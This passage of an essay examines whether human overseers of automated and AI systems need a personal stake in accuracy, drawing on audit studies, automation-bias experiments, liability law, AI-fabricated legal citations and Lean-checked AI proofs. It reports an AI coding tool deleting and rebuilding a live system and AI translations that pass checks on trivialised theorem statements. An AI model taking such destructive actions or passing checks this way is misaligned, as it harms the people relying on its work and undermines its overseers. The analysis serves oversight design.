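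About a fifth of the spending was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which would not have proved theft in court. Officials may also have turned to favours that the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken thinks these jobs probably replaced some of the stolen money, though the relatives may have been good workers.

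### Parents who chose which day to report

Parents have a more personal stake in whether their children's teachers come to school. *Improving Teacher Attendance using a Locally Managed Monitoring Scheme* (Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues, 2014) compared parents with head teachers as monitors in rural Uganda. The monitors reported by text message which teachers were present. In some schools, teachers earned a bonus if the reports showed regular attendance, while in others the reports had no financial consequences. Researchers made surprise visits to check who was there.

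In the first term, parents' reports overstated attendance by 18 percentage points and head teachers' reports by 10, but parents did not file false reports more often. On days with both a report and a surprise visit, the two groups were about equally likely to mark an absent teacher as present, and they rarely marked a present teacher as absent. The gap in overstatement is therefore weaker evidence against shared fate than it seems.

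The difference came from the days parents chose to report. They had to report only once a week, and teachers' attendance was 12 percentage points higher on the days they reported than on other days. Head teachers had to report daily to be sure of the bonuses, so they had little chance to pick a good day. The parents' choices may have been innocent. Market days, for example, might have kept both parents and teachers away from school.

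An overseer who chooses what to check can give a misleading picture without saying anything false. The same could happen if a benefits agency let officers choose which of their files were audited. Choosing the files at random would prevent this, whatever the officers had at stake.

Parents' monitoring did not significantly improve attendance. When head teachers monitored and teachers could earn bonuses, attendance was 11 points higher than in schools without monitoring. But parents were useful for checking head teachers' reports. In one pilot, a teacher earned the bonus only if both the head teacher and a parent had marked them present on the same day, and early results showed fewer false reports. Occasionally checking a head teacher's report is much less work for a parent than monitoring the school alone.

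*Pay for locally monitored performance* (Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues, 2018) followed schools for a full year, comparing 25 where head teachers' reports triggered bonuses with 20 where the reports did not and 40 that had no monitoring. The bonus was worth about 12% of an average teacher's monthly salary. It seemed to invite collusion, because a head teacher could please a colleague by lying and could also claim a bonus for their own reported attendance.

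Attendance rose by eight percentage points in the bonus schools. Head teachers there marked absent teachers as present on 8% of the teacher-days that researchers checked, compared with 7% in the schools without bonuses. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had too few schools to rule out a modest increase in lying. Unreported absences fell from 16% to 7% of teacher-days, mainly because head teachers reported more often.

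Cilliers and colleagues explain this as a bargain. A head teacher who wants lessons to take place can use the bonus to persuade teachers to come. This explanation depends on the head teacher having something close to purpose, since one who did not care about attendance would have no reason to ask for it in return for a good report. A financial interest in one verdict did less damage here than in Gujarat, perhaps because these monitors also wanted teachers to attend.

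### People who oversee machines

Pollution readings and attendance registers have fairly clear right answers, but an overseer of an AI system often has to judge one plausible-looking answer after another. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of experts in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that marked student tests. They had to check 82 answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds for each.

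Participants often began by checking every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they looked for the kinds of answers to which the AI was likely to give undeserved points, or made sure borderline cases got a fair mark. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep a reviewer interested, but there is no reason to think the enjoyable tests contain the most errors.

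The groups said it would help to have a clear account of their responsibilities and some insight into how the AI reached its marks. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other overseers. Faas and colleagues used these wishes, and research into what makes jobs satisfying, to advise on designing software for overseers. They aim to sustain overseers' motivation through the work itself, without adding penalties.

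This is a serious alternative to the stake condition, but the workshops did not compare the two. Nobody gained or lost money by missing an error, and the groups designed interfaces on paper without measuring whether they would help catch more errors. The workshops do illustrate a limit on stakes. A fine for every missed error would have given participants a stronger reason to read carefully, but they would still have had only 15 seconds per answer.

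The experiments that changed whether overseers had to answer for their work involved older kinds of automation. Aviation researchers wanted to know why people with a computerised aid sometimes missed problems that people without one noticed. In *Automation*, Skitka described a simulation in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

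The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed it about four times out of six, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (89 versus 84), so removing it would not have been an improvement.

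*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested whether accountability would help professional pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers varied whether the pilots expected to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, whichever group they were in.

The feeling might have made these pilots careful, or careful pilots might be more likely to report it. Either way, the researchers had not managed to create it. Pilots already answer to their airlines and regulators, and on a real flight their own lives depend on their work, so expecting to explain a simulation to a researcher may have added very little.

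Accountability had more effect on students. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but not if they were accountable, so accountability seems to have reduced the harm from a bad aid.

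These experiments provide only a modest basis for AI policy. The students worked briefly on tasks with gauges and targets, and had no job to lose. Unlike a cockpit gauge, a modern language model can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. The experiments suggest that an extra requirement to give reasons may help people who do not already feel answerable, but do little for those who do.

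### Who asks for the reasons

Accountability has mixed effects outside cockpits too. Experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in the 1980s found that it could reduce some biases and encourage more complex thought, as Wilkins notes in a thesis on people and automation. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that having to justify a judgment sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes increases it.

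According to Lerner and Tetlock, people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. Above all, people should not know what the audience already thinks.

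If an officer knows which decision her manager prefers, the easiest way to prepare to justify her own is to agree. In signal detection terms, she moves her threshold towards the manager's preference and has no need to read the file more closely. If she doesn't know what the manager will say, she has to prepare for objections from either side, which she can only do by looking at the evidence. If she is asked for her reasons only after she has committed herself, she may spend her effort on defending the decision instead.

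This is awkward for an agency that has just bought an AI system, because officers can guess that managers would like the system to be right. A request to "explain your decisions" may then sound like a request to explain overrides. The agency could reduce the problem by asking for reasons on randomly chosen files, including approvals, and by having someone who has not seen the system's recommendation do the asking. It would also have to tell officers about this procedure before they start a case.

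Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, make a similar point about company managers. People who are held accountable often work harder and decide better, but a manager who tries to guess what an outside party would prefer may decide worse. A manager who must defend a figure in the accounts might therefore choose the adviser, human or algorithm, that is easier to defend, even if another is more accurate.

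Accountability can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to accuracy. In León, Chiou and Wilkins, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent, and half of them expected to justify their strategy, which made them share more. That may be useful between partners, but an overseer who becomes more cooperative towards a machine is not necessarily a better check on it.

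### More effort and the same mistakes

Perhaps these stakes were too small, since few people would do much to avoid an awkward conversation with a researcher. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), the economist Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested much larger stakes with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some earned nothing extra for correct answers, some could earn a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn a hundred times that, which was more than a month's income.

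The questions tested for well-known errors of reasoning, two of which matter a great deal to overseers. One is base-rate neglect, which means paying too little attention to how common something is. A reviewer who forgets that only 2% of recommendations are wrong will trust her suspicions too much. The other is anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. A machine's recommendation could easily have this effect on someone who sees it before opening the file.

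With the very high payments, students spent about 40% longer on the questions, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Most of the improvement was on questions where the obvious answer was wrong and a little more thought revealed the mistake. The money made students try harder, but they did not know how to use the extra effort.

Enke and colleagues studied puzzles, not oversight, and the students had no training or chance to practise. A benefits officer can ring an employer or ask for another document, while a student with a puzzle has only her own reasoning. Effort is more likely to improve sensitivity when the checker can get more evidence. This may explain why money had such different effects on the Gujarat auditors, who could get more evidence, and the Nairobi students, who mostly could not.

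Legal liability is another large stake. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, studied its effect in the American military health system. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue over negligent care, but their family members could, as could patients treated at civilian hospitals. When some military hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

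Doctors who could be sued seem to have ordered more care to protect themselves rather than made better diagnoses, because one would expect better diagnoses to improve patients' outcomes, and the extra care brought no measurable benefit. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed illness, but not over an unnecessary test, has a reason to order tests on weaker suspicion. She would be like the reviewer who catches more errors by overriding more often, but without the measurable gain.

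The doctors with immunity still had a good deal to lose. The military could discipline them, and their colleagues could see poor work. They had also chosen a profession in which most people want their patients to recover. So the result shows only that the threat of a lawsuit added little to the stake they already had, not that doctors need no stake. Differences in patients' health may also have been too small for the study to detect.

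### The evidence for each kind of stake

The table sorts the results by what the checkers could gain or lose.

| Kind of stake | Where it was present | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Gujarat's auditors under the old system | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Pay for accuracy, with repeat checks | The new system of Duflo and colleagues | False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though other rules changed too |
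| Shared fate | Olken's villagers and the Ugandan parents | Villagers protected their own wages, but parents and villagers did little for the common good |
| Having to give reasons | Pilots and students with automated aids | Students made fewer errors, while pilots showed no significant change |
| Large payments for correct answers | Students in Nairobi | They took 40% longer and did little better |
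| Legal liability | Doctors whose patients could sue | Somewhat more spending, with no measurable gain in health |

These results favour the helpfulness version of the stake condition, with qualifications. A stake in accuracy helps when a checker could find the truth but has been avoiding it, and when someone independent can tell whether she found it. It helps much less when she lacks the time, skill or information to do better, and a stake in the verdict can be worse than no stake.

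None of these studies can settle the reliability version, which says that checkers without a stake do not keep up their work. The longest experiment lasted two years, and its auditors had conflicting interests at the start, so it never compared checkers who had something to lose with disinterested ones. Olken changed the prospects of the officials who built the roads rather than those of the auditors, and the Ugandan bonuses went mainly to the teachers being monitored. Participants in the cockpit experiments were accountable only for a single session, and their careers were not at stake.

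None of these experiments varied what the overseers of a working AI system stood to lose and then recorded both their missed errors and their wrongful overrides. An agency could do this by randomly dividing its own officers into one group whose pay depends on accuracy, one that only has to explain a random sample of its decisions, and one that faces neither condition. By planting errors and correct cases, it could test whether each group's ability to tell them apart had changed or only its readiness to override.

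The third group would be the most informative. If its officers became careless after a year or two while the others did not, the reliability version would gain the support it now lacks. The agency should also identify beforehand which officers query odd payslips without being told to, because if the condition holds, even they will become careless once they have nothing to lose.

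## Consequences without control: the overseer who is there to take the blame

Some overseers have a great deal to lose but still cannot stop the error in front of them, and they may then be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the human operator is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

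### Four minutes over the Atlantic

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Brazil to France in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots were overseeing an autopilot, and their own lives were at risk, so they had as large a stake in accuracy as an overseer can have.

The aircraft was an Airbus A330, whose computer normally blocks any command that would make it stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep it up. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring systems than controlling the aircraft.

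Those two were in the cockpit when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. Without a reliable reading, the autopilot disconnected, leaving them to fly the plane, and the stall protection stopped working. An alarm signalled the change. One of them pulled back on his stick, perhaps by instinct, and the nose rose. Seconds later, a synthetic voice announced a stall. Pilots learn in training to lower the nose in a stall, and these two had more than 30,000 feet in which to do it.

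The design of the cockpit made this harder. At one point, one pilot was pushing his stick forward while the other was pulling his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air, normally about 3 degrees, reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the right move, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The senior pilot had joined them by then, but he could not save the aircraft either. It hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

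Other people had known about part of the problem and had much longer to act. Airbus knew that the tubes on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, although research had shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly. French investigators listed the frozen tubes, the cockpit's signals, poor training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots.

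Elish does not claim that the pilots did nothing wrong, and she thinks they had enough information to recover. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less information. In March 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to judge the water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

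Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to appear mainly right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

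The pilots of Flight 447 met both parts of the purpose-and-stake condition. They were trying to find out what was wrong, and their lives depended on it. Purpose and stake are only meant to be necessary, so the pilots' failure doesn't refute the condition. But no penalty could have made them try harder, and more practice at flying by hand might have saved them.

### Exposure in proportion to control

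Elish's cases suggest that it is unfair for anyone to bear more of the consequences of an error than their control over it justifies. Control here includes what a person could have known as well as what they could have done.

The principle need not weaken incentives. Suppose 10 of the benefits officer's 200 daily recommendations are wrong, and even the most careful officers catch only six of them at two minutes a file. If the agency fines her £100 for each error she misses, she pays £400 a day even when she catches all six. If it fines her only for misses beyond the first four, she pays nothing on such a day, but each error she catches, up to the sixth, still saves her £100. She therefore has the same incentive to take care under both schemes. In practice the agency would have to average over many days, since some errors are harder to spot than others.

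One objection is that overseers might avoid control to avoid blame. An officer who never learns to read a payslip can truthfully say she could not have spotted a forged one. The principle therefore has to count control a person could reasonably have acquired.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after its software failed to recognise her. Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking built into the car, a modified Volvo. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

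She could have watched the road, so it was fair that she faced some consequences. But people's attention drifts when they monitor a machine that is nearly always right, as Htin points out, and Uber gave her that job anyway. By the fairness principle, it was wrong that the person with the least control over the design of the job faced the most serious charge.

### Answering without being at fault

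Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that an overseer who had no control at all over an error must often still answer for it. In his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child through sheer bad luck, still owes the parents an account of what happened. He can simply say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, but he would wrong them if he walked away as though it had nothing to do with him.

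Kiener separates this from blame and from strict liability, the legal rule under which someone must pay or face punishment even if they took every precaution. On Kiener's account, a person who shows they took proper care escapes blame but still owes an answer. So a claimant could fairly ask the benefits officer about a wrongful refusal that the officer had no way of spotting, but the agency could not fairly fine her for it.

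A case in Delaware came close to this. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct because their brief cited legal authorities that AI had made up. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

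Kiener thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible, whereas others see a responsibility gap. Engineers, testers, regulators, executives and users may all have contributed to an accident with a self-driving car, and all had some obligation to guard against it. A small contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer, but does not remove it. Questioning everyone is not feasible, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can help by volunteering to answer, since questioning a volunteer is not unjust.

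An employer could abuse this solution by writing the offer into the overseer's contract. The officer would then have "volunteered" to answer for a system that other people built and bought, and that they told her to check in two minutes. If she were the only person at a public hearing, she would also look like the culprit, even if philosophers distinguish answering from being to blame. To keep the two separate, the agency would also have to send the manager who set the target of 200 files and someone from the company that built the system.

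Kiener's argument also does not cover the difficulties of responsibility for omissions, which matter a great deal for overseers. An officer who presses "approve" has contributed to the refusal by acting, but a safety driver who fails to brake has contributed to a harm only if failing to prevent it counts as contributing.

### Why overseers stop overriding

Exposure can also make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues warned that overseers who must justify each override may stop overriding.

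Suppose the benefits officer is 80% sure a recommendation is wrong. Overriding it means writing a report, which takes effort she values at £10. If she approves a wrong recommendation, there is a 1% chance that someone will trace the error to her and she will receive a reprimand, which she would pay £500 to avoid. The expected cost of approving is therefore £4 (0.8 × 0.01 × £500), less than the £10 cost of overriding, so she approves. She would approve even if she were certain the recommendation was wrong, because the expected cost would still be only £5.

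Studies of how people judge doctors suggest that agreeing with a machine can be safer in court too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor as jurors might. An AI system recommended a drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who accepted it more leniently than one who rejected it. A doctor who rejected a recommendation for an unusual dose and gave the standard one got no similar protection.

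*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and about 73% did when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. The lung cancer results were similar.

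Those participants may have been reasonable, since the system's warning was correct and a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But a radiologist who expects jurors to treat any disagreement this way may report whatever the system flags, including its false alarms. In the brain bleed case, telling participants how often the system raised false alarms made them much less likely to side with the patient, so presenting such evidence in court might reduce the pressure to report everything flagged. All of these participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

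Some overseers can be blamed whatever they decide. Htin describes social workers who use algorithms to make decisions about child welfare or housing. If they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for enforcing its bias. Fear of blame gives these social workers a reason to leave the job, but no reason to prefer the right answer.

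### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers are a better test of whether a stake works, because they usually have control as well as something to lose. A lawyer who drafts a brief with AI can check a citation by looking up the case, and courts can punish her if she files a fake one. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Some later penalties were much larger. A New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

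Invented citations have kept reaching the courts anyway. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that relied on material AI had made up. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but many involve lawyers. In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 885 American entries involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. Where an entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

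Hundreds of lawyers with money and a reputation to lose still failed to make a simple check, which shows that a stake does not guarantee care. We cannot tell from the count whether sanctions make lawyers more careful than they would otherwise be, which would be more useful to know.

The total in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a running count of past cases, not a rate, so it would not fall even if every lawyer in the United States began checking citations tomorrow. Charlotin warns that the database does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) adds that the only visible cases are those in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

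People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, but comparing their entries with lawyers' can't show which group is more careful, because nobody knows how many documents each has filed using AI. If American lawyers had filed 100,000 documents written with AI and people representing themselves had filed 20,000, the 587 and 885 entries would be 0.6% and 4.4% of the filings, and lawyers would look far more careful. If lawyers had filed 20,000 and the others 200,000, the rates would be 2.9% and 0.4%, and lawyers would look worse. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of 100 British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, and warns against reading these shares as error rates.

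Even with the right totals, the two groups would differ in more than what they stand to lose. Lawyers have legal training and better research tools. And people who represent themselves still stand to lose their case, which may matter more to them than a $3,000 fine would to a lawyer.

The recent trend is equally hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Fear of sanctions might explain the fall, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer fake citations reach the courts mainly because AI tools produce fewer, and lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before.

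Researchers could test whether sanctions work by taking random samples of filings from courts that raised their penalties and from similar courts that did not, then running every citation through an automated checker. The checker would also catch fake cases that no judge or opponent noticed. Comparing samples from before and after the increase would help separate the effect of the penalties from improvements in AI, which should affect both groups.

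### Who is liable now

European Union law on who must pay when an AI system causes harm is changing. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue anyone whose fault in building or using an AI system had led to harm. In some cases, courts would have presumed a causal link between the fault and what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which leaves such claims to national law.

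*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) treats the withdrawal as part of a wider regulatory retreat. But the proposal would have done little for people harmed by decisions that a human had reviewed. According to its preamble, it did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If the system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove a defect or a causal link, a court can presume either one, provided the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer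 can then try to rebut the presumption.

The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid liability by blaming an overseer. If a defective system misses a tumour and a tired radiologist misses it too, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the radiologist's mistake. National law may still allow the manufacturer to recover some of the money from the hospital or the radiologist afterwards.

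The benefits claimant gains much less from the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, such as an unpaid benefit. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, whereas the agency decided how many files the officer had to review. The table shows whom a claimant in the EU might pursue after a wrongful refusal.

| Who | Possible basis for a claim | Main difficulty |
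|---|---|---|
| The company that built the system | Revised Product Liability Directive | Does not cover a missing payment by itself |
| The agency | An appeal, national liability law, or the GDPR if the agency broke data protection rules | The claimant has to find out about the error and, for damages, prove a breach of the law |
| The officer | National negligence law, where it allows claims against individual officials | She may have had no way to spot the error, and may have little money |

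### Moving the stake to the firm

The agency chose the system, hired the officer and set her target, so it is fairer to charge the agency than to charge her. Htin adds an economic argument, based on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For many errors overseers miss, that is the organisation that designed their job or the developer that built the system. Htin would require deployers to design oversight around what people can do, and developers to show that their systems are robust enough to oversee.

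However large her fine, the officer cannot give herself more time, but the agency can by hiring a second officer. Suppose this would cost it £150 a day, and the two officers, with 100 files each, would catch nine of the day's 10 errors instead of six. Hiring her saves the agency money if each missed error costs it more than £50. If each missed error does £200 of harm to a claimant, the second officer prevents £600 of harm a day and is well worth hiring.

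But an agency that only compensates people who complain may not hire her. If one victim in 10 claims successfully, the three extra errors cost the agency £60 a day on average, and it saves a net £90 a day by leaving things as they are. It would hire her only if each successful claim cost it more than £500. So even when the stake moves to the agency, someone still has to find the errors that victims don't, through audits or planted cases.

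A firm can also try to pass the blame back down to the human reviewer. Medsker and Virmani argue that a required human review often works as a "liability shield", because a company can point to the person who should have stopped the error. They describe a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025, which happened when its AI coding tool, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of fixing a fault in it. Amazon blamed "user error", saying an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that nobody could have interrupted the tool in time. That may be true of the final minutes, but narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and Amazon had not applied its two-person approval rule to the tool's actions.

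Companies sometimes fail to pass on the blame. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812 to a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The passenger knew what he had lost and who had misled him, and the sum was small enough for a simple tribunal. A claimant has none of these advantages if she never learns that a machine recommended refusing her claim.

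Public agencies raise a further problem because they pay with public money. When the Australian government compensated the victims of Robodebt, taxpayers paid, not the managers who had set the targets. A fine may change how an agency designs its officers' jobs only if particular managers expect to be held responsible for the caseload, the training and the error rate. Those managers would then be the ones with a stake in accuracy, and the principle of fairness would apply to them too, since a minister may have cut their budget.

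Moving the stake upwards also changes the condition, which now requires only that someone with control over the oversight has something to lose, even if the overseer does not. An agency that bears the consequences of its officers' errors may still want each officer to have a small stake, and it can arrange this fairly by penalising only what she controls. She can decide whether to open a file, even if she can't decide how long she has to read it. The agency could therefore discipline her for approving files without opening them, but bear the consequences of errors she could not have found in two minutes.

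## Checks that have nothing to lose: instruments, proof checkers and AI reviewers

Nobody can discipline a circuit breaker the way a welfare agency can discipline an officer who approves files without opening them. When a household circuit carries too much current, a metal strip inside the breaker heats up and bends, releasing a spring that cuts the power. If an electrician replaced the breaker with plain wire, the next overload could start a fire. So the breaker passes the removal test, although it has no job or reputation to lose and nothing is good or bad for it.

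The breaker isn't trying to find anything out either, so it counts against the conceptual version of both conditions. The argument for the purpose condition relied on the officer who overrides a random tenth of recommendations to look busy, which hardly anyone would call checking. But the reason may be that her overrides have nothing to do with what is in the files, whereas the breaker's response depends on the current. Perhaps a check only has to respond differently to right and wrong cases, and people usually do that by trying to find out which is which.

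A proof checker does a job that mathematicians used to leave to expert referees. A defender of the stake condition could object that a circuit breaker reacts to a current without examining any decision or argument, but that objection is harder to make about a proof checker.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. The idea is about a century old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) explains that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each one must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B".

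A proof might have three lines: "12 is a multiple of 4", "if 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even", and "12 is even". The last line follows from the other two. If somebody changes the first line to "12 is a multiple of 3", the last line no longer follows, and a checker rejects the proof even though that line is still true. The checker only has to compare each line with the axioms and the lines before it, which requires no insight.

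Lean uses a richer logic than Hilbert's, in which a proof of "if A, then B" works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If it is given a proof of something else, Lean reports an error. People rarely write out every step. They use commands called tactics, which search for the steps and assemble them into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof but cannot get an invalid one accepted.

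Anyone writing a proof in Lean can fill a gap with the word "sorry" and come back to it later. Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom, which a user can find by printing the axioms the theorem depends on.

### What mathematicians accepted in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta reported that a check by the proof checker Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, published three results verified in Lean but held back another because the checker, which has nothing to lose, had not finished checking it.

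In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) time, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than any fixed positive multiple of *n*, so no such *c* exists. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. Both companies supplied Lean proofs.

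Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow, a specialist in this field, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Lean may not have been his only reason, since two other researchers had already posted simpler proofs. Still, many people who believe such results have never followed the argument. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is basically an appeal to authority, which would make Lean an authority that cannot be embarrassed if it is wrong.

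OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Three retractions are too few to compare error rates, but a wrong sign in a proof is the kind of error that Lean's kernel reliably catches.

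### Whether it is the right theorem

Defenders of the condition can reply that devices check only what somebody has fully specified. A person must still judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the original theorem, which is a real limitation. A change in word order can make a statement trivial. "Somebody in the room is at least as tall as everyone in it" means that the room has a tallest person. "For everyone in the room, somebody in it is at least as tall" is trivially true, because each person is as tall as themselves. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows the same mistake in the theorem that every continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, which becomes trivial if the translator puts "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. Lean would rightly accept a correct proof of the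 trivial statement.

Such slips can be common. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a test in which an AI system had to translate 823 textbook problems into Lean and prove them. It produced verified proofs for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the textbook problems. AI systems have improved since that test in March, but the kernel still cannot detect this kind of error.

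Formal code may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a passage from the Xena post about 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper announced a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so a reader could go wrong just by assuming that Lean had checked a paper's main result because the paper came with Lean code.

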